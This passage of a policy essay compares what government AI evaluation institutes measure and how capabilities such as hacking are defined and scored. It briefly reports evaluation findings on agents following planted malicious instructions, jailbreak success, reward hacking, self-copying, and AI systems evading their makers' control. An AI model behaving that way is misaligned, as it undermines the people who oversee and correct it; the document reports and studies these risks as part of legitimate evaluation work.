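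They illustrate this with an attacker who uses a model to find unknown flaws in open-source software. HonestCyberEval, the cheapest of three tests, points the model to the section of code that contains a planted flaw. Failure despite this help is reassuring, but success is only a weak sign of danger. BountyBench is closer to the way security experts work and covers more stages of an attack, but it takes more effort to set up. CyberGym covers the most flaws and seems to cost the most to run. No test beats another on both information and burden, so the regulator might begin with HonestCyberEval and use the more demanding tests only if it saw signs of higher risk.

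Mougan and colleagues use "informational value" to mean how much a test reveals about a risk. In the earlier example, the value of information is how much a test improves a decision. The perfect test revealed the same amount to both governments, but it was worth 8 to the one that could restrict the model and 0 to the one that couldn't. Proportionality helps a regulator choose among tests of a risk it already has reason to examine, but it is less help to an institute still deciding which risks to examine.

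Mougan and colleagues acknowledge that the method also leaves large gaps. Nobody has established how informative a test must be to count as suitable, or how to tell when two tests are equally effective. The last step needs what they call a "scientifically grounded normative judgment", and a regulator in another country could judge the same results differently. But flaws in open-source software are much the same everywhere, so two regulators might well start with the same three tests and stop at different points.

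### Early warning, changing purposes and small budgets

An institute that waits until a minister faces a decision may start measuring too late. By then it will have no earlier scores to compare with, and the developer may have withdrawn the older models it would need to test.

A defender of purpose-specific measurement can reply that the decision only has to be possible, even if nobody is considering it yet. If the probability of danger in the first example were 0.05 instead of 0.2, the government would leave the model alone, at an expected loss of 5, and nobody in the ministry would be discussing restrictions. A perfect test would still be worth 4.5, because it might show that restrictions were needed. INESIA's light first tests fit this reply, since their purpose is to decide whether to test more closely.

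The reply works for dangers somebody has already imagined, but it doesn't help much with others. Wei also describes a "boiling frog" problem, in which each new model is only slightly more dangerous than the last, so no single release prompts action, but the increases add up. His remedies include tying results to risk thresholds. That requires an institute to keep measuring the same capability through years in which no decision depends on the score, so the early-warning objection still holds. But that objection supports a stable list more than a common one, because each institute could keep its own record. The case for a common list is strongest where all the institutes would measure the same capability anyway, as with hacking.

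A weaker objection is that purposes can change faster than evaluators can build tests. The Network, for example, dropped "safety" from its name a year after its first meeting. But officials' tasks usually outlast the policies of the day. A foreign ministry will review draft treaties under any government. The Singapore institute also suggests ways to work quickly, such as starting with a small sample of test cases and generating variations on a good initial set. A common set would have the same problem, since ten governments would probably take longer to revise a list than one would. The objection does apply to the most expensive methods. Wei ranks human uplift studies as the most expensive. These are usually randomised trials of how much an AI model improves people's ability to do something. A government shouldn't begin one unless it expects to care about the result when the trial ends.

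Cost is the hardest objection to answer. Inria has launched a research programme on the safety and reliability of AI systems with a budget of €13.5 million, according to LaLIST's *Lancement du programme Évaluation de l'IA* (2026). Many small states couldn't afford that. They don't have to build everything themselves. Choosing a target is cheap, existing benchmarks are fairly cheap to run, and a government with no way to act on a danger can skip the tests for it. But in Wei's ranking, more realistic tests cost more, so a test that closely matches a country's own services is likely to be expensive. The country can't easily borrow one either, because nobody else has much reason to test its advice service for farmers.

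A government without its own tests may also have a weaker position with developers. In Alliancy's *L'Inria doit faire de la recherche de très haut niveau dans l'urgence*, Inria's head, Bruno Sportisse, says the point is to have "nos propres critères" (our own criteria), because developers find it worthwhile to talk to an evaluator with its own test benches. When asked which criteria were right, he avoided the question and cited the International AI Safety Report. Even a well-funded institute that wants its own tests seems to rely on shared science to decide what they should cover.

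Small states could pool their money with others that face the same decision. Five countries considering the same triage software could pay for one good test and still set their own conditions for buying the software. They would then have a common set of measurements, but a small one chosen for a specific purpose. Pooling would work less well for a country whose needs no other country shares, and that country would also gain the most from a test of its own.

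## What governments measure now

If governments need different evidence about AI, their institutes should be testing for different things. Comparing their tests is only a rough way to check whether those needs differ, since an institute may choose a test because it is cheap or already exists, and some institutes keep results secret. Still, the comparison shows where governments have put scarce money and staff.

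The table compares four of the Network's ten members. It leaves out Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya and South Korea, so it can't show how far the whole Network agrees.

| Member | Mandate | Power over developers | What it names | What it has published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States (CAISI) | Test commercial AI for risks to national security and compare American models with rivals' | None; developers cooperate voluntarily | Cyber, biosecurity, chemical weapons, foreign influence | Tests of Chinese models on hacking, software, science, mathematics, safeguards and resistance to hijacking |
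| United Kingdom (UK AISI) | Study the security risks of advanced AI | None | Cyber, chemical and biological misuse, loss of control, persuasion | Tests in these areas, including simulated attacks on company networks |
| European Union (AI Office) | Enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models | Can demand information, test models and impose fines | Cyber, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, loss of control, harmful manipulation | A code under which developers run the tests |
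| Singapore (AI Safety Institute) | Improve the testing of AI systems | None | Safety and fitness of deployed systems, behaviour in different languages | Guidance on testing systems and joint tests in several languages |

Japan's institute probably belongs with the British and American ones. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, an overview from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, groups the three together as technical bodies that lack regulatory powers and test for risks such as cyber, chemical and biological misuse.

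### National security in the United States

CAISI leads unclassified tests of capabilities that could threaten national security. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, which sets out the mandate under the centre's new name, says these tests should focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". CAISI also checks rivals' systems for backdoors and foreign influence and tracks how widely people adopt them. It must also guard American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. That duty could make it wary of a common set that a foreign regulator might enforce, although NIST doesn't draw this conclusion.

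CAISI depends on developers' willingness to cooperate. It announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 and later renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to the trade news site MeriTalk. In May 2026 it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The agreements allow testing in classified settings.

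Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed, because national-security tests are meant to find the most that a model can do. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), a report on a Chinese model, CAISI tested the American comparison models with their system-level safeguards switched off but the safeguards within the models still in place. The American scores therefore don't describe the products that the public uses, which have all their safeguards on. CAISI downloaded the Chinese models and ran them on its own servers, so it didn't need their developers' help.

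CAISI has published reports on at least five Chinese releases, from DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot AI. The first, in September 2025, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. It included several measurements beyond capability:

- Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as leading American ones to follow malicious instructions planted to divert them from the user's task.
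- That model answered 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak (a prompt that gets around a model's refusals). The American models answered 8%.
- DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did.
- Downloads of DeepSeek models had risen by nearly 1,000% since January 2025.

The first result matters to anyone who deploys an AI agent. The last two are closely tied to American policy, since NIST traces CAISI's work on foreign influence and adoption to the AI Action Plan. Another government might also want to test for propaganda, but it would have to decide whose propaganda to look for.

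CAISI's other published work is closer to a general security test. In October 2026 Scale AI released DualChem, a chemistry benchmark it had built with CAISI and tried on about 30 models. The models typically answered about half the questions correctly, and the best reached about 67%. FedScoop reported that models usually answered even when they recognised that a question could have a harmful use. In November NIST asked for comments on a draft guide, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) ("SI", short for "super intelligence", is the administration's term for AI). So CAISI's methods are moving towards measuring how much a model helps a person, as well as what it can answer alone.

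The public record gives a lopsided picture of what CAISI measures. In June 2026, administration officials told it to stop publishing assessments while they carried out a new executive order, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. At least two reports still appeared in July, both on Chinese models. The order asked developers to submit advanced models voluntarily up to 30 days before release to other partners, and called for a framework for testing them. MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight* reported in August that the administration had not disclosed the framework's contents. The headline of Gold's *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (2026) indicates that it was still secret on 6 October.

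A month later, AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported that CAISI had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether it runs the same tests on American models as on Chinese ones. Devin Lynch, a former White House cyber official quoted in the trade publication Cybersecurity Dive, had already argued that CAISI should define and publish "what it's testing for, not just who it's testing with".

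### Britain, the EU and Singapore

UK AISI also has no regulatory powers, but it is much larger. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* says it has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. AP reports that its budget is about eight times as large. Transformer also says that recent safety documents from OpenAI and Anthropic listed several vulnerabilities found by UK AISI and none found by CAISI. With more people, UK AISI can cover more capabilities, so differences in what the two bodies measure need not reflect different national needs.

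When Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, the government emphasised chemical and biological weapons, cyber attacks and crimes such as fraud. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, also covered persuasion and the capabilities that could help a model escape human control, such as copying itself to another computer.

In July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3, a Chinese model that its developer, Moonshot AI, was about to make freely downloadable. They gave it two kinds of hacking task. In one, it had to build working attacks from known flaws in the software that runs code in the Chrome browser. In the other, it had to break through a simulated company network called The Last Ones, which UK AISI had used in earlier tests.

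*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored 32% on the browser tasks, ahead of GLM-5.2 at 24%. The assessment also included a simulated attack on a network of about 20 machines, which would take an expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 completed 17 of the 32 steps on average, against 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models, and it completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. The institutes concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended business systems on its own if someone directed it and gave it initial access. The simulation had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the results are weak evidence about attacks on a well-defended company.

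The EU AI Office is the only one of the four that can compel developers to act. Since August 2026 it has been able to demand information from developers, test their models and fine them up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI offers developers a way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter, which applies to the most advanced models, names four systemic risks that developers must always assess:

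1. Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, where a model helps someone to make or use such weapons.
2. Loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down a model.
3. Cyber offence, where a model enables large or sophisticated attacks on computer systems.
4. Harmful manipulation, where a model is used to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large groups or important decision-makers.

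The list is a minimum, because developers also have to look for other systemic risks. Unlike CAISI's list, it specifies what companies have to examine before they sell a model in Europe. It leaves them some choice of tests, so two developers could both comply with the Code without producing comparable scores.

Singapore's institute argues for testing whole systems, and its own work starts with the product. In its summary of that work, it says evaluators need operational and domain expertise as well as technical skill (Singapore AI Safety Institute, 2026). It has also led joint tests by the Network in several languages, including Malay and Kiswahili. Singapore has four official languages, so a chatbot that is safe only in English would be a practical problem there.

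### Where the lists overlap

These counts come from the four members in the table. They are minimums, because an institute may test for something it hasn't named in public.

| What the institutes name | Members | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber attack | US, UK, EU | 3 |
| Chemical and biological misuse | US, UK, EU | 3 |
| Loss of control | UK, EU | 2 |
| Persuasion or manipulation | UK, EU | 2 |
| AI systems in real use | US, Singapore | 2 |
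| Behaviour in different languages | Singapore | 1 |
| Foreign propaganda and adoption of foreign models | US | 1 |

If IAPS's general description applies to Japan, the counts for hacking and for chemical and biological weapons would each rise to four out of five. So the overlap is strongest in these two areas, where the argument from cross-border misuse is also strongest. Agreement falls quickly in the rows below them.

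The United States doesn't appear in the row for loss of control. NIST's *Careers at CAISI* describes six teams and doesn't name loss of control as a subject for any of them. The agent security team comes closest, because it studies reward hacking, in which a system gets a high score in a way its designers didn't intend. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that in October 2026, NIST and two American security agencies issued ten voluntary practices for incidents in which AI agents act without instruction and undermine the controls on them. The practices tell developers how to detect, contain and report such an incident, but they don't commit CAISI to measuring how capable a model is of causing one. American officials evidently take the danger seriously, so the gap between the American and European lists may be smaller than it looks in the table.

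The row for systems in real use also groups together work with different aims. CAISI's applied systems team studies how AI affects productivity and what people prefer in their own work. Singapore's guidance is about whether a particular product is safe and fit for its job. A hospital could find that an AI tool saves its doctors an hour a day but makes too many dangerous mistakes.

### Two meanings of "cyber"

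Even where government tests overlap most, the overlap is partly in name only. When CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 without a partner, the "cyber" score came from capture-the-flag challenges, in which the player breaks into deliberately weak software to find a hidden piece of text. When it tested Kimi K3 with UK AISI, "cyber" meant attacking browser software and getting through the simulated network. DeepSeek V4's 32% on the capture-the-flag challenges therefore can't be compared directly with Kimi K3's 32% on the browser tasks.

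Kimi K3 may be better at hacking than DeepSeek V4, though an official who saw only the word and the number would think they were equally good. GLM-5.2, which took both tests, did better than DeepSeek V4 on the capture-the-flag challenges, scoring 39%, but worse than Kimi K3 on the browser tasks. This comparison is tentative because DeepSeek V4's score is only an estimate.

CAISI's scores for models that took both tests show that the difference isn't only a matter of scale:

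| Model | Browser attacks (ExploitBench) | Capture the flag (CTF-Archive-Diamond) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos Preview | 57% | 66% |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.5 | 41% | 71% |
| Anthropic's Opus 4.8 | 38% | 48% |
| Z.ai's GLM-5.2 | 21% | 39% |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 score almost the same on browser attacks, but GPT-5.5 is 22 points ahead at capture the flag. Mythos Preview is far ahead of GPT-5.5 on browser attacks and slightly behind it at capture the flag, by a margin small enough to be chance. A government that used only the capture-the-flag test would have no reason to worry more about Mythos Preview than about GPT-5.5.

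Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome on the browser tasks, which is running code of its choice, while the best models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks. In the network test, however, it got through the whole simulated network once. The browser result would reassure a company that makes browsers, but a small hospital with old, badly protected computers should pay more attention to the network result.

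CAISI's combined estimate of cyber capability doesn't fully solve the problem, because models on the same chart, under the same label, were tested on different sets of tasks. Kimi K3's estimate was based only on the browser tasks, while the other models' estimates used more tasks from more areas of hacking. The institutes disclosed this and gave Kimi K3 a wider margin of error.

GLM-5.2's score on the browser tasks themselves also varied, from 21% in CAISI's early July report to 24% in the joint report about two weeks later. The joint report doesn't explain this small gap.

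Safeguards can also look stronger or weaker depending on the test. CAISI gave GLM-5.2 a set of 30 plainly malicious requests about hacking, and the model refused most of them. It never refused on ten browser tasks that required it to build real attacks but weren't framed as openly malicious. The two results could support contradictory headlines about how the model handles dangerous requests.

### Why the lists overlap

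The overlap on hacking and weapons may reflect a need that governments share, but institutes may also have copied one another or taken the list from the few companies that build the most advanced models. The published record contains some evidence about the cause, but not enough to establish it.

All ten members of the Network had signed the Bletchley Declaration at the first AI safety summit in November 2023. The declaration singled out cybersecurity and biotechnology, and mentioned disinformation and problems of control. Governments that had just signed the same text were likely to give their new institutes similar lists of what to measure. Agreement among the institutes is therefore weaker evidence of shared need than it would be if each government had chosen independently.

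Developers had their own lists. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, its December 2023 policy for dealing with dangerous capabilities, tracked cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The EU's four systemic risks are nearly the same. People also move between companies and institutes. Transformer notes that Paul Christiano, CAISI's head of AI safety, used to work on alignment at OpenAI. IAPS reports that some analysts thought the early institutes' close relationship with industry might affect their impartiality. None of this shows that the developers were wrong about the dangers, and governments and companies may simply have listened to the same researchers.

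Other evidence suggests that company influence does not fully explain what governments measure. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its tracked categories in April 2025, but the EU kept harmful manipulation in the Code it published three months later. CAISI can test Chinese models for hacking skill without their developers' cooperation, and does so, which means access to American companies can't be the only reason it measures that skill. CAISI may still have learned from American companies what to look for.

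Better evidence would come from how governments chose their lists and what they did with the results:

- **Independent threat assessments.** If a country's police and intelligence agencies had ranked AI-assisted hacking highly in their own work before its institute existed, that would point to need. A list that repeated another institute's wording, with no national assessment behind it, would suggest imitation.
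- **Spending.** An institute that needs a measurement should be willing to build a test and keep running it when money is short. One that copied the item might name it and never test it.
- **Responses to developers.** If institutes regularly dropped a capability soon after the main developers did, company influence would be the likelier explanation. The EU's decision on manipulation is one case in the other direction.
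- **Use in decisions.** If officials regularly acted on a test's results, that would point to need.

CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models days before the administration restricted access to them, but Transformer reports that CAISI's evaluations had little influence on the decision. This is a reason not to treat the number of tests a government runs as a measure of how much it needs them. The government may still have needed these evaluations, since officials may have ignored useful evidence or already decided what to do.

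It is easier to tell why institutes test for the same things when the danger is new, because they have less of an old list to copy. The American guidance on agents that act without instruction came after reports of AI systems evading their makers' control. If several institutes now build tests for that behaviour, and each can point to incidents that affected its own country, shared need would explain the overlap better than it does for the lists of 2023. Company influence would still be hard to rule out, because members of a NIST consortium gave feedback on the American guidance and developers usually know about such incidents before anyone else.

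## Whether a capability can be defined the same way for everyone

A common set depends on every government meaning the same thing by a word like "language" or "hacking". The OECD ran into this problem early in AI and the Future of Skills, the project that later produced its nine scales. In October 2020 it held a workshop for psychologists and computer scientists. It hoped to find a single taxonomy (a classification of capabilities) with a suitable test for each entry, which seemed realistic because psychologists already had several detailed taxonomies of human abilities. But the experts advised the OECD to combine several approaches, according to Elliott in *Building an assessment of artificial intelligence capabilities*.

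One reason was that tests designed for people can mislead when an AI system takes them. Any test covers only a sample of what the examiner cares about. An adult who can define rare words can almost certainly follow a simple conversation, so examiners rarely check. An AI system might define the words but lack the common sense the examiner took for granted. Testers therefore have to check AI systems for abilities they would rarely check in an adult. Some of the experts borrowed ideas from research on young children and animals.

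The other reason was that tests of isolated capabilities and tests of complete tasks give evaluators different information. A system can fail at a job because one of its capabilities is too weak or because it can't combine them. Separate tests help find the weak capability, but only the whole job shows whether the capabilities work together. Elliott's examples of language tests range from a vocabulary test to a several-hour exam for manufacturing technicians that includes discussing how to build a component from technical drawings. Two governments could agree to measure language but choose tests from opposite ends of this range.

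The specialists at the workshop had good reason to find a single taxonomy but preferred not to rely on one. This doesn't show that a common definition is impossible, and Elliott still hoped for a rough consensus in time.

### Rating what a task demands

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026), in *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, a paper in *Nature*, start with the tasks. They rate how much of each capability a question demands, then find out how much demand a model can meet. They call the method ADeLe, for "annotated demand levels", and it has four steps:

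1. **Write the rubrics.** There are 18, each describing levels of demand from 0 to 5 and above, with sample questions. Eleven cover general capabilities, such as logical reasoning, attention and understanding what other people think. Five cover knowledge of broad fields. The other two cover how unusual a question is and how much material it involves, either of which can make it harder.
2. **Rate the questions.** OpenAI's GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions on all 18 scales. The questions came from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks.
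3. **Test a model and plot its success against demand.** At level 3 for logical reasoning, for example, the plot includes only questions that demand no more than 3 on any other scale. Otherwise the model might fail for lack of chemistry, say, and the evaluator would blame its logic.
4. **Fit an S-shaped curve and read off the ability.** A model's ability is the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time.

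In a 2025 preprint of the paper, Zhou and colleagues use a well-known psychological test as an example. Sally leaves a marble in a basket, and Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away. To say where Sally will look for the marble, the reader has to understand that she wrongly believes it is still in the basket. This question might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning.

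The general form of such a curve is

p = σ(k(a − d))

Here p is the probability of success, a is the model's ability, d is the demand and k is how steeply success falls as demand rises. CAISI uses the same logistic function, σ, to compare models. Its scale is based on item response theory, in which evaluators usually estimate a task's difficulty from how a group of models performed on it. In ADeLe the demand comes from the rubric, so testing another model doesn't change the measured ability of the ones already tested.

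A small model that DeepSeek trained on the output of its R1 reasoning model has a quantitative ability of 4.5. A typical question from GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, has a quantitative demand of 2. If k is 2, a value invented for this example, the model should succeed with probability σ(2 × (4.5 − 2)), or 99%. At a demand of 4 the probability is 73%, and at 5 it is 27%. If the model's ability fell to 3, it would still solve 88% of the questions with a demand of 2, but at an ability of 1 it would solve only 12%.

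The model scored 90.5% on GSM8K and 13.3% on OlymMATH Hard, a set of competition problems with demands of around 4 and sometimes 5. The OlymMATH Hard score is lower than the curve suggests, probably because the problems are demanding on several scales at once and a model can fail by falling short on any one of them.

### What the scales revealed about 15 models and 20 benchmarks

Zhou and colleagues tested 15 language models from OpenAI, Meta's Llama family and DeepSeek. Larger models scored higher on knowledge. Models trained to reason at length before answering were better at logic and mathematics, as expected, but also at understanding what people think.

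The benchmark results are less favorable to a common set. A benchmark for a capability should include questions that demand widely varying levels of it and little of anything else. Zhou and colleagues set numerical limits for both conditions, and none of the 20 benchmarks met both. One set of civil service exam questions was meant to test logical reasoning, but by these criteria it was sensitive only to knowledge of the applied and social sciences. A benchmark of medical calculations mostly tested whether a model could pay attention to all the information it was given. The researchers chose the limits themselves, and some benchmarks would presumably pass under looser ones.

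GPQA, the source of CAISI's science questions, has the same problem when evaluators treat it as a test of reasoning. Its questions require less reasoning than the competition problems in OlymMATH Easy, but much more scientific knowledge. The small DeepSeek model scored 59.1% on GPQA and 61.8% on OlymMATH Easy. If one institute reported the first score as "reasoning" and another reported the second, the similarity between their results would be almost a coincidence.

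Zhou and colleagues also used the ratings to predict which questions a model would answer correctly. They measured success by taking one question the model got right and one it got wrong, and checking how often the prediction gave the first a better chance. A coin toss would manage 0.5, and a perfect predictor 1. Averaged over the 15 models, with more weight on the more accurate ones, the results were:

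| What they predicted | Score |
|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 |
| Questions from new tasks | 0.81 |
| Questions from new benchmarks | 0.75 |

On familiar tasks, a Llama model trained to make the same predictions from the question text did about as well as the ratings. It fell behind on new tasks, where it scored 0.79, and further behind on new benchmarks. Even on new benchmarks, the probabilities based on the ratings were off by only about 4 percentage points on average. A ministry could therefore get a decent estimate of how often a model would fail at a new kind of work, but it would be much less sure which answers were wrong.

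Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary by one of the organisations behind the work, claims about 88% accuracy on new tasks for models such as GPT-4o. That figure seems to be the score of 0.88 for GPT-4o on familiar tasks, which isn't a percentage of correct predictions. A later essay by the ADeLe Team gives GPT-4o's score on new tasks as 0.85.

The prediction results don't prove that the 18 capabilities are the right ones. The predictor learned from each model's past answers how the ratings relate to success, rather than simply comparing the model's 18 abilities with the task's demands. So the ratings contain useful information, but another set of scales might contain as much.

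### What the same answers can mean

Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, argue that evaluators who treat a score as a capability are already assuming a theory of what the capability is, usually without saying so. They want evaluators to state the theory. They describe several that psychologists and educational testers developed for people, and an invented test of hacking shows how much the choice can matter. Each model answers four questions of equal difficulty:

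| Question | Skill required | Weight | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Finding a flaw | 1 | Wrong | Right |
| 2 | Finding a flaw | 1 | Wrong | Right |
| 3 | Writing an attack | 2 | Right | Wrong |
| 4 | Writing an attack | 2 | Right | Wrong |

Most AI evaluations score a model by the share of questions it answers correctly. This assumes that an observed score is a true score plus random error, and that every question is equally informative. Two models that both score 50% therefore count as equally capable.

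**Item response theory.** The probability of a right answer is σ(wθ − b), where θ is ability, b is difficulty and w is the question's weight. A question has a high weight if success on it separates able models from weak ones sharply. With b set to 0 for all four questions, the best estimate of θ is the value at which a model's expected weighted score equals its actual one. X's weighted score is 4, so

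2σ(θ) + 4σ(2θ) = 4

which gives θ ≈ 0.42. Y's weighted score is 2, which gives θ ≈ −0.42. X is now clearly the more capable hacker. CAISI's formula has no such weights, so it would rate them equal again.

**Skill mastery.** An evaluator can instead treat capability as a list of skills that a model has or lacks. X can only write attacks and Y can only find flaws, so neither is better overall. Suppose a fifth question asks the model to find a flaw and then attack it. The evaluator assumes that a model without the necessary skills has a 5% chance of guessing correctly, and that a model with them has a 10% chance of slipping. X and Y then each have a 5% chance of success if the question needs both skills, or a 90% chance if there is more than one way to solve it and either skill is enough.

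A security agency could arrive at either figure without testing anything new. It could fix this by asking the fifth question. A theory of capability matters most when the test leaves out what the agency wants to know about, as tests normally do with real attacks.

With real models, the choice of theory made less difference to the rankings. Jo and Wilson tested seven open models on eight tasks, and average scores and item response theory ranked them in mostly the same order. However, one model from the Qwen family had the same accuracy on two tasks but a higher estimated ability on the one with harder questions. The list of skills also affected the results. When Jo and Wilson added "world knowledge" as a separate skill, the models' scores for social reasoning rose markedly, although their answers hadn't changed. Poor film recommendations had previously counted against social reasoning, but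 could now be attributed partly to a lack of world knowledge.

Evaluators have to make the choice themselves, because studies that tried to derive the number of capabilities from data on language models have variously found one, two or three. The ADeLe Team attributes the disagreement mainly to the studies' use of different models and benchmarks. If every model in a study can read fluently, for example, reading explains none of the differences between them, so the analysis won't detect it as a capability.

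Jo and Wilson propose an "Evaluation Card" on which evaluators would record what a higher score means, how the tasks are structured and which conditions they held fixed. Where possible, evaluators would also check whether their conclusions hold under a different theory. Institutes could do this without agreeing on a single target.

Some evaluators may think it unnecessary to define a capability, because they care only whether a test predicts what happens in practice. This is a good objection for a government with one decision to make. If a test reliably predicts which triage systems will harm patients, the health ministry hardly needs a theory of what the test measures. The objection is less convincing for a common set, because governments with different decisions to make have no single outcome to predict, so they need to agree on what a score means if they want to share it.

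### How a gap can grow and shrink at the same time

Governments also use measurements to judge whether rivals are catching up, and the answer can depend on which measure they use. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) compares developers whose spending on computing power grows exponentially with developers on a fixed budget. Better chips and algorithms help both, so models built on the fixed budget keep improving, but more slowly. The slower developers eventually catch up on any measure with a ceiling, such as a percentage score, but they never catch up on many measures without one.

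METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", which is the length of task, measured by how long people take, that the model completes 50% of the time. This measure has no upper limit. Suppose that models in countries A and B both start with a time horizon of one hour, and that A's quadruples every year while B's doubles. These growth rates are invented, but the success rates below use METR's finding that a model's time horizon is about five times the length of task it completes 80% of the time.

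| Year | A's horizon | B's horizon | A's success on one-hour tasks | B's success on one-hour tasks | How far B is behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 hours | 2 hours | 77% | 65% | 6 months |
| 2 | 16 hours | 4 hours | 92% | 77% | 1 year |
| 4 | 256 hours | 16 hours | 99% | 92% | 2 years |
| 6 | 4,096 hours | 64 hours | 99.9% | 97% | 3 years |

A's lead in time horizon grows from 2 hours to more than 4,000. Its lead in success rate on one-hour tasks rises from 12 percentage points to 15, then falls to about 3. In year 6, an official could correctly report either that B was three years behind A or that it was three percentage points behind. CAISI measured the gap in time when it estimated that DeepSeek V4 was about eight months behind the frontier.

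Even the success rates can be read in two ways. B's model fails about one and a half times as often as A's in year 1, and more than 30 times as often in year 6. The difference between 97% and 99.9% may not matter much to someone who checks every answer, but it may determine which model someone chooses if they want to leave it to work alone.

Fogelson and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which one measure shows the gap between the United States and China growing while a similar measure shows it shrinking.

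They also work out when the slower side catches up on a measure without a ceiling. Suppose that A's computing power C quadruples each year and B's doubles, both starting from 1. After t years, log₂ log₂ C is 1 + log₂ t for A and log₂ t for B, so the gap is always 1. B catches up on any well-behaved measure that grows more slowly than this double logarithm. Otherwise the gap persists or widens. A double logarithm grows extremely slowly, so B would probably catch up on few measures without a ceiling.

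These are long-run results, and the table shows that a gap can widen before it closes. A leading company might also keep its best algorithms secret, or become unable to afford further increases in spending. In either case, an official still has to know how much a difference in scores matters before deciding whether a gap is large.

The same question affects which policies governments should expect to work. Export controls on chips slow a rival's growth in computing power. If governments worry about a capability for which ability beyond a certain level makes no difference, such as helping a novice through a fixed set of steps towards a weapon, controls can only delay the rival. Controls might preserve a lasting lead if the concern is how many targets a rival can attack or how quickly. Two governments could therefore agree to measure hacking but choose scales that favour opposite policies.

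### Whether general scales could serve several governments

ADeLe is attractive for a common set because governments could share its scales without sharing their tasks. A foreign ministry could rate the demands of reviewing a draft treaty, and a farm ministry could rate the demands of answering questions about crops. Each could then compare its tasks with the same published profile of a model. A ministry with secret tasks could rate them privately. Zhou and colleagues have made their software public and say that policymakers and regulators can add their own scales.

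The scales aren't neutral, though. In the supplement to the *Nature* paper, Zhou and colleagues accept that "all taxonomies are culture-laden", partly because a concept may fit some cultures better than others. The ADeLe Team found that the initial choice of taxonomy matters little as long as evaluators check how well it predicts each model's results and keep the scales that help. If so, governments would lose little whether they accepted somebody else's taxonomy or kept their own. But the choice may still matter, because the two other taxonomies tried in the *Nature* paper, both much coarser, predicted performance less well.

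The first version is also out of date. It covers text only, its newest models are from the period of GPT-4o and o1, and it has very few good questions at level 5 or above. Institutes would have to extend the scales without changing what the existing levels mean, or they would lose the comparison over time that makes a common set useful.

The larger gap is in dangerous capabilities, because none of the 18 scales measures hacking or help with weapons, which more governments already say they test than any other area. A model with a high level of natural science knowledge might be more useful to someone making a weapon, but the scale doesn't distinguish that knowledge from what a biology teacher needs. The supplement leaves safety demands to future work. There are signs that this work has begun, as *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026), a paper on measuring what models tend to do, reuses the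 rubrics. Someone could write a hacking scale, but they would have to decide whether stealth counts for more than speed, and a bank and an army might want different answers.

The 50% mark would be a problem even on a perfect hacking scale, because users need different success rates. A hospital that uses a model to calculate doses needs it to be right nearly every time, whereas an attacker who can keep trying needs to succeed only once. If each independent attempt has a 10% chance of success, ten attempts give a 65% chance of at least one success.

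In the earlier example, the model had an ability of 4.5 and a steepness of 2. It would succeed 99% of the time at tasks with a demand of 2.2, and 10% of the time at tasks with a demand of 5.6. The hospital should look at the first figure and the security agency at the second, rather than at the official ability of 4.5. The two organisations can still share the curve, but the agency would be relying on the part above level 5, where there are the fewest questions and the curve is mostly extrapolated.

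Institutes could therefore leave more of the policy decision to governments by publishing success rates at every level of demand or length of task, along with any single score. From those rates, one government could calculate a time horizon and another a failure rate. The governments would still have to agree beforehand on what makes a task demanding, and a government that cared about something the rubrics left out, such as whether an attack sets off alarms, couldn't work it out from those rates.

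## Whether results hold across institutes and languages

A common set lets institutes divide the work only if each can rely on the others' results. The Network's members had this division in mind from the start. *Fostering global AI safety* (2024), a European Commission announcement from the day of the Network's first meeting, gives their eventual aim as "complementary testing".

The members have since published three joint exercises. In all three, they cared more about how to test than about the scores. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, looked for a later joint exercise and found none. (The July 2026 test of Kimi K3 involved only the British and American institutes.)

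### Three institutes test one model

In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on the same public benchmarks. They described the results in the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*.

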